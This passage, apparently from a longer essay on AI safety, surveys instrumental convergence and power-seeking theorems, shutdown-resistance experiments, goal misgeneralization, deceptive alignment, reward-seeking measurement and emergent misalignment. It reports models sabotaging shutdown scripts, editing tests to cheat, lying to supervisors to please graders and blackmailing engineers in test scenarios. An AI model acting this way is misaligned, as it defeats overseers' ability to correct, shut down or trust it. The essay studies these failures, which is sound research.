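The thesis lets us predict behaviour without knowing the goal behind it. *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article, gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could recognise it as the work of technologically advanced aliens before we knew what it did, because so many purposes would require a machine like that.

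Staying alive in Atari games is a small example of such a subgoal in existing software. It helps an agent whose objective is to finish the game, and also one rewarded only for curiosity.

### A theorem about keeping options open

That last example comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* aims to replace the informal argument with a proof, and a case with four possible end states illustrates its central idea. A robot can accept shutdown and stay "off" for ever, or it can drive to a junction that leads to three rooms and stay for ever in whichever it likes best. Only the end states carry reward, and each of the four has a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

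The robot should accept shutdown only if "off" has the highest of the four values. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is the better choice with probability 1/4 and the junction with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms behind the junction, that second probability would be 99%.

The theorem also holds for any fixed set of values, not just random draws. For example, the values 10, 7, 4 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the 10 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues' proof pairs each assignment where "off" is best with a different one where the junction is better, by swapping the values of "off" and the first room. Shutdown therefore can't be the best choice in more than half of the assignments. Their general theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run, and it covers any two sets of outcomes where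 one set contains a relabelled copy of the other.

They also define power, as the average success an agent could have across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from state $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction in front converts the total to an amount per step. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The robot that drives to the junction is seeking power in this sense, and doing so is optimal for most reward functions.

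The result applies to the video game Pac-Man if we treat "game over" as a state that the player can't leave. A player who survives can still reach thousands of endings, whereas dying at once leads to only one. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from Pac-Man's score.

Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they noted that in complicated environments even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. They conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also pointed out that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers try to write good ones.

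### Useful to have and likely to pursue

Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it achieve its goals. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one because the attempt would take years and probably fail. In an earlier draft, Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources or improve its own thinking would delay the milk.

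Gallow, a philosopher, then grants the assumption most favourable to Bostrom, that the AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and works out which choices those desires would tend to favour. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. Two of the biases can conflict. More plans begin with a move that keeps options open, but those plans leave more to chance, and Gallow says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

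Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent which drops its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. It can take every necessary means while it has the goal, and once it drops the goal, those means are no longer required. This seems right about what rationality demands at the moment of change, but it's less reassuring about a machine that scores future plans by its present goal. Such a machine would give a low score to any plan in which it later stopped pursuing that goal.

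Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how far agents would go to gain power. Money would help him, and he works for a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that many agents would seek power however much it harmed everyone else, and Thorstad finds no such argument in Bostrom's thesis or in the theorem.

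### What the theorem counts

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a closed network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value counting sheep about as much as being off, then the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

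We can see how much depends on the assumptions by changing them in the four-state case.

| Assumption | Chance that the junction is the better choice |
|---|---|
| All four values are independent draws from one distribution | 75% |
| The same, but the three rooms always share one value | 50% |
| "Off" has a fixed value of 0.9, and the rooms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 27% |
| Nine Dreamland states replace "off", and all twelve values are independent draws | 25% |

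Designers can influence only the third row. The rooms are the better choice only if at least one is worth more than 0.9, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that we learn little about a trained agent by reassigning its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more wicked ways to assign the values, but doesn't make him any more likely to be wicked. He argues that a trained AI likewise learns its values from an environment that people chose, so it isn't merely lucky if it prefers shutdown to doing harm.

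In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theory from optimal agents to trained ones. They assume that a trained agent ends up with some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. Those rewards constrain how it values the situations it met in training but leave open how it values new ones. Krakovna and Kramár prove that if shutdown first comes up in a new situation, the agent will probably avoid it, because the swapping argument still applies to the values left open. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

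These replies weaken the objection that the theory covers only perfect agents. They don't answer Thorstad's point about old ladies, because they still work only if all arrangements of the values that training left open are about equally likely. If training on thousands of situations teaches a system something general about harm, those values won't be arbitrary.

Thorstad is too quick to assume that an AI system that can identify the right action will take it. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could identify the right answer, but the agents that hacked impossible programming tests could often identify what they were doing as cheating.

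### The charge of incoherence

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) goes further than either philosopher. Arepo, who writes as a non-expert, argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have made any real prediction, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. On the best reading Arepo can find, the concept predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good model should. Arepo criticises writers who used it to explain the Hugging Face break-in, and warns that overreliance on it may have helped justify warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

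The complaint about definitions has some merit. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers one account based on raising the goal's probability and another based on fit, and concludes that neither supports the frightening conclusion. But "incoherent" is too strong, because a vague thesis can have precise versions, some true and some false, and Turner and colleagues' version is precise enough to calculate with.

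Tarsney's verdict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) seems the fairest. He formalises the thesis that power is a useful subgoal for a wide range of objectives, and finds at least an element of truth in it. But he thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give, though he expects it to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

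Most of this debate is about whether AI systems would disempower humanity and what holds for all possible goals. A system that never sets its own objective could be unsafe without disempowering humanity, and showing this doesn't require a claim about all possible goals. People usually know what task they gave an agent. If it has ten problems to solve and someone is about to switch it off after the third, staying on would help it finish, whatever is true of agents with other goals. Researchers can test whether the agent tries to stay on.

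### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test, described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model is given access to a command line and a short series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warns the model that requesting the next problem will run a script that shuts its machine down. The model can request the problem anyway and accept shutdown, or interfere, for example by overwriting the script with a harmless command. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions.

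When the prompt didn't mention shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Palisade then tried firmer wordings, up to telling the models that the instruction to allow shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". These reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

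The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, and some models did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Palisade because developers generally intend models to give the system prompt more weight.

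Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a more ordinary explanation. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's environment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be the main job. When the team said explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. The same wording also ended it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the team removed the conflict and asked Gemini to shut itself down mid-task, it always complied.

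Palisade and Google DeepMind thus gave OpenAI's models similar-sounding instructions but got different results. Small differences in wording may be responsible, which is a concern if people mean to rely on such instructions. Ambiguity also can't easily explain a model that disables the script in nearly every run after being explicitly told to leave it alone.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that most results from models other than the most resistant one might be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes three claims that people tend to confuse: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that future systems will do so when the result would be catastrophic. Palisade's experiment supports the first claim. It tested models from 2025, and a maths quiz provides little evidence about the third.

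Google DeepMind's explanation is good evidence against the idea that Gemini pursued survival for its own sake, but the case still counts against the safety claim. If Gemini disabled the script to finish its problems, then resisting shutdown was a subgoal of an objective people had given it, as Omohundro predicted of the chess robot. The instruction was ambiguous about priorities, but nobody who wrote it wanted the model to rewrite the shutdown script.

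A later experiment fits this explanation less well. Fortune (2026) reported University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing the way humans protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. If so, the behaviour came from dispositions learned in training and was not a step towards finishing a task.

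### When a subgoal outlasts its goal

The parent in Newell and Simon's example stops needing the telephone as soon as his car starts. A trained system may keep pursuing a subgoal for some time after it is no longer needed, because the system stores the subgoal's value separately from the reasons for pursuing it.

The cleaning robot learned to value opening a door at 9 and vacuuming on the spot at 1, because the room behind the door held 10 points' worth of dust. If someone then cleans the room permanently, the robot will still open the door, and its estimate for doing so won't change, because its estimate for the room is still 10. When it vacuums there and earns nothing, it lowers its estimate for the room to 0. The next time, it opens the door again because its estimate for that action is still 9, and that estimate falls to 0 only after this second opening. If the engineers switched off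 its learning before they shipped it, the robot will keep opening the door for as long as it runs.

Animals do something similar. In 1982, Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and the sugar was then paired with illness. The rats pressed the lever less after this, except for those that had practised for a long time, which kept pressing. Their pressing had come to depend less on wanting the sugar.

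An option can also outlast its purpose within a single task, because it runs until its own stopping condition is met. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent with accurate estimates of its options' values never does worse, and may do better, if it drops an option as soon as another is worth more. To do this, the agent must constantly recheck those values, and it can only use the estimates it has, accurate or not.

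It is unsettled whether resistance to shutdown could become a lasting goal in this way. One commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suspected that there is a gradient between resisting to finish the current task and having a general goal of self-preservation. Palisade later reported that models resisted more often when told they would never run again after shutdown. That might be a sign of self-preservation, but a model that never runs again can't finish its problems, so the finding is also consistent with resisting to finish the task. A cleaner test would be to announce the shutdown after the model had finished all its tasks.

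Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that reinforcement learning, and the characters that models learn to play, can leave a model inclined to seek power even when power serves no further goal. Such a model might be excellent at hacking, where it can check each step, but poor at judging whether a whole plan makes sense. It could then carry out a dangerous step of a plan that had no chance of succeeding. Taylor supports this with invented scenarios, not measurements. If he is right, showing that seizing power is a bad way to achieve the system's assigned objective wouldn't help, because the system would no longer be seeking power to achieve that objective.

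## Goals learned in training that differ from the reward

Taylor's worry about power-seeking is one case of a wider problem. Training can give a system goals that don't serve the objective its developers set, even if they write a reward that captures exactly what they want. A reward scores behaviour only in the situations that come up during training, and several goals may lead to the same behaviour in all of them. We imagined a robot vacuum that drives to the window because the dust in its training flats always lay there. Researchers have since built real cases, and they have begun to measure a related problem in language models.

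### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

Suppose engineers train an agent on a reward $R$ that matches their wishes perfectly. Let $R'$ be a rival reward that gives the same number in every situation the agent meets in training, but not everywhere else:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) \text{ throughout training}, \qquad R'(s,a) \neq R(s,a) \text{ in some new situations.}$$

In the simplest training method, the reward affects the network's weights only through $G$, the total reward that followed each action. If the engineers replaced $R$ with $R'$, every $G$ would stay the same, and so would every update. With the same starting weights and the same random choices, training would produce an identical network. The network's behavior in new situations therefore can't depend on which of the two rewards the engineers intended. Writing $R$ more carefully wouldn't help, because $R$ was already right.

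In a toy example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), Alice wants an assistant to book her flights. She likes low prices, strongly prefers non-stop flights and dislikes flying at night. The assistant searches for weights on price, stops and night flying that would explain her past bookings. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but 1, −5 and 2 also fit the bookings.

| Flight | Score with Alice's true weights | Score with the rival weights |
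|---|---|---|
| **First past choice:** price 7, non-stop, night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| **Second past choice:** price 8, non-stop, night (booked) | −11 | 10 |
| Price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| **New choice:** price 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

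Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice booked each time. But an assistant with the rival weights acts as though she enjoys expensive night flights, and it would book her the worse of the two new flights. The mistake is possible because every non-stop flight in her history left at night. One past choice between two non-stop flights, like the new choice in the table, would have ruled out the rival weights.

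*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this argument by proving that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The lemma shows only that this can happen, because ambiguity doesn't determine which goal the agent will learn. That depends on the learner's biases (the patterns its network and training method pick up most easily) and partly on chance.

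### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first demonstrations of learned goals that differ from the reward in deep neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising routes.

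After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In the notation of the formal argument, $R$ gives 10 points for touching the coin and $R'$ gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. The two gave the same reward in every training level, and the agent behaved as though it had learned $R'$.

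Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define how low the reward has to be, though the exact threshold matters little in CoinRun.) Unlike the boat that circled to collect power-ups and scored well on a faulty reward, the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and scored badly on it.

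They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. When that share was 2%, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so as a baseline the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them. The influence can't have been strong, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They also found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

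Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make such a difference, even though an agent that always misses the coin in those levels loses 10 points in only one level out of fifty, which lowers its average from 10 to 9.8. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if levels that expose a wrong goal are rare enough, an agent can pursue that goal and still come close to the best possible average. It recommends training on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is highest. An agent that misses a moved coin has a regret of the full 10 points in that level, however rare such levels are. An adversary that looks for high regret would therefore keep choosing these levels until the agent learned to go for the coin, and the paper proves that this method is robust.

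However, the adversary can only choose among levels that the engineers' software can generate. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had fixed its position themselves. Shah and colleagues see the core difficulty with varied training as the need for engineers to anticipate every feature that might matter later. Their examples of features that stayed fixed throughout training include the absence of a pandemic and of a major world war.

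### Which goal the agent learns

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference for colour came from the learner.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that agents will learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they depend on simpler features or come up more often. A game with keys and chests illustrates the second reason. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it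 opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Collecting keys had been a useful subgoal in training, and the agent kept pursuing it after it stopped being useful.

A single agent can also contain more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead and was used only to train the policy. The critic's estimates rose near the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value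 to being at the wall.

These experiments each had one stage of training, whereas a language model goes through several. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 ways, often in several stages, and tested each in more than 250 new environments. It aimed to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history, and says comparatively little is known about how the two are related.

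### A misleading guide and a pointless question

Langosco and colleagues built their environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues also describe a case that arose by accident. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a correct order that changed from game to game. The agent received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

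The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its network received its past rewards as an input, so it had enough information to notice the mistake and try another order. In training, following the expert had meant visiting the spheres in the right order, and the agent had learned to follow its guide.

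Their language-model case involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was $6 + 2$, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but in every example the computer had asked at least one question first, and the model picked up that pattern.

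*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) created the same kind of ambiguity in language models' reward by training them on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the models learned to pursue the answer's position.

We can't tell from these cases how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to go wrong, and they call for work on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. But a few clear cases are enough to refute the safety claim as a general rule. In CoinRun, people chose the right reward, and the agent still competently pursued something else. Kaplan could call this a bug, but nobody could find it by checking the objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a badly specified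 goal and a wrong lesson from training as separate ways a system can end up with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and illustrates the second with the coin experiment.

### Learned optimizers

The theory came before the experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described training as a search through possible networks for one that scores well on an objective. They asked what would happen if the network it found also worked by searching, this time through possible actions for one that scores well on an objective of the network's own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Engineers choose the objective of the outer search but not of the inner one, and training keeps any inner objective that leads to good scores.

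They also described a more troubling possibility, deceptive alignment. A network might pursue some other goal, understand that its developers would change it if they noticed, and therefore behave well until training was over. Shah and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that is waiting to pursue a different goal. Both behave identically in training, so developers couldn't tell them apart by their scores, even if the scoring were perfect. This argument shows that a deceptive system could pass training, but not how likely training is to produce one.

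Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the CoinRun result isn't evidence of a learned optimizer. An agent can run to the right without any internal search, and one that does search might have the correct objective. The safety claim holds as long as the agent competently steers towards the wrong place, whatever happens inside it.

### Whether trained systems want reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner, who also worked on the theorem about power, disputed the assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. In his view, reward is best understood as something that changes the network by strengthening whatever activity led to the reward.

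Suppose a trainer presses a button to give a robot reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The network activity that led to the reward had to do with rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that activity. Later the robot might work out that the button triggers the changes to its network. It could press the button itself, but this would make it care more about buttons and less about rubbish, so a robot that cares about getting rubbish into bins has a reason not to press it.

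Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the object and reaching red things. Wanting reward is therefore only one of the goals the agent could learn. The agent with the misleading guide fits this view well, since it kept following the guide even though it could observe its reward falling.

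His argument is weaker for language models, and he has since said so. He doubted that agents would come to seek reward partly because they know nothing about it early in training. But a language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there for training to strengthen. In the follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he considers reward-seeking for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also points out that a model that cheats on a programming test isn't necessarily seeking reward and may only have found an unintended way to pass.

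### The comparison with evolution

Turner, Hubinger and many others compare training with evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, love and status, which used to go along with having descendants. When contraception separated sex from reproduction, people kept wanting sex. Langosco and colleagues see this as an example of the general pattern, because the things people want are easier to pursue than having many descendants and bring results sooner.

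The comparison between evolution and training has limits. Natural selection acts on genes, which only set up a brain that then does most of its learning during life, whereas training directly adjusts the network that acts. *two notions of a goal* argues that people are born aiming for very few specific states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. Also, nobody supervised evolution, but engineers who notice that an agent ignores the coin can move the coin and train the agent again.

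A person's own learning may be a closer parallel to training than evolution is, though the evidence is mixed on whether people come to value the reward itself. Most people come to care about their friends or their dog, and would refuse a drug that gave them more pleasure than either. But others get addicted, and many seem to value pleasure at least a little for its own sake. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but we need experiments to find out what training does to a language model.

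### Models that follow their grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers, so the model could learn the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. More varied training cannot rule this goal out. In the coin game, engineers could separate getting the coin from reaching the end of the level by moving the coin. But a language model's reward is the grader's score, so a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets full reward in every training situation. If the grader makes mistakes, such a model will get more reward than one that does what its developers intended.

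Researchers use the term "reward-seeking" for a model adjusting its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Not all reward hacking is reward-seeking, because a model can cheat out of habit, for example by always adding a line that skips difficult tests, without any notion of a grader. Reward-seeking does not always involve hacking either, since a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

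Some of the evidence comes from models' written reasoning. On OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported in March 2026 that the company's o3 model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight over one stretch of its reinforcement learning. The share of safety tests in which it remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asked a copy of o3 from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

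Models can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and what they write often doesn't match what they do. Asking them about the belief doesn't work well either. If a prompt describes what the grader rewards, a capable model may treat the prompt as a possible test and do what it predicts the testers want to see.

### How to measure reward-seeking

In July 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way around this problem. Their full paper is Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The method changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too:

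1. The researchers pick a harmless choice of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. They invent a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions while somebody else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. They also invent the reverse.
3. Another language model writes thousands of documents set in each world, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.
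4. The researchers train one copy of the model on the first world's documents and a second copy on the other's.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap,

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $f$ is the style in question, here comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. The first term is how often a model uses comprehensions if it believes that the grader wants them and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it uses them if it believes the opposite. If the two copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 points. A model that always sided with the grader would score 100, one that ignored both parties 0, and one that always sided with the other party −100.

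The two parties must want conflicting things. In early trials, the researchers taught models only what one party wanted, and the models often inferred that the others wanted it too, so a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly found that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

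### What the measurements found

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in a run that trained the model's capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader gap tended to grow during training, whichever party they set against the grader. The gap between two other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so a stronger response to documents in general doesn't fully explain the growth. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

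A more worrying experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders demanded that the model finish the task by any means.

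| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so learning that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty barely reduced its lying. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it. The checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended largely on what it thought would score well.

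The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap was 86 points, up from 33 in the original. This figure covers only the choice between loops and comprehensions on short Python tasks. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood also had the impression that Kimi had learned cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than how to edit them.

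Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the upward trend comes from a single training run of one model, that most of the tasks were short, and that training on the documents might have changed the models in unnoticed ways. Their method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further reason, such as to avoid being modified, so it doesn't settle the question Turner raised. This matters less for the safety claim, because in either case the late checkpoint lied to a supervisor when its developers wanted honesty.

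Safety training may fix some of this, but it is hard to tell how much. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader. In a test with an impossible programming task, such reasoning barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

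### When narrow training spreads

Developers who train a model to have one habit may also change much of its other behavior. In the best-known cases, called "emergent misalignment", training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful advice, reward hacking and even unpopular aesthetic tastes among the kinds of examples that have had this effect.

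In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real programming environments, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things that no reward had encouraged, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. Since the cheating was the same, this result makes more sense if the model was learning what sort of system it was as well as which actions to take. Cheating is much easier to reconcile with being a well-behaved assistant when the developers permit it. Højmark and colleagues caution that this remedy is only partial.

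The spread isn't inevitable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the late o3 checkpoint and found no misaligned answers, although the model reasoned a great deal about its graders. This may be because successful cheating had stayed very rare in that training run.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. Training Claude on scenarios like the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. They had more success training it on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These look quite different from the test, because the user is the one under temptation.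 According to the blog post *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The post also reports that training on responses that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, and that the same responses without the reasoning helped less.

The same ambiguity as in CoinRun may explain this result. A model trained only on blackmail scenarios could learn to be decent or just to refuse in scenarios of that kind, and it would score equally well either way. The narrower lesson is of little use when the model is advising a stranger about a different problem.

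Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. However, a model that had only learned to recognise such tests would also get a perfect score. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Measuring the grader gap for honesty in these Claude models would help to show whether they learned to behave well or only to recognise tests.

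## How to tell whether a system has a goal

A sceptic could accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that the systems had goals. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have learned only to move right and jump over obstacles. On this view, researchers who say it was pursuing the end of the level are mistaking a habit for a goal. The objection matters because a system that only has habits should be easier to stop than one that pursues a goal.

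### The intentional stance and its rival

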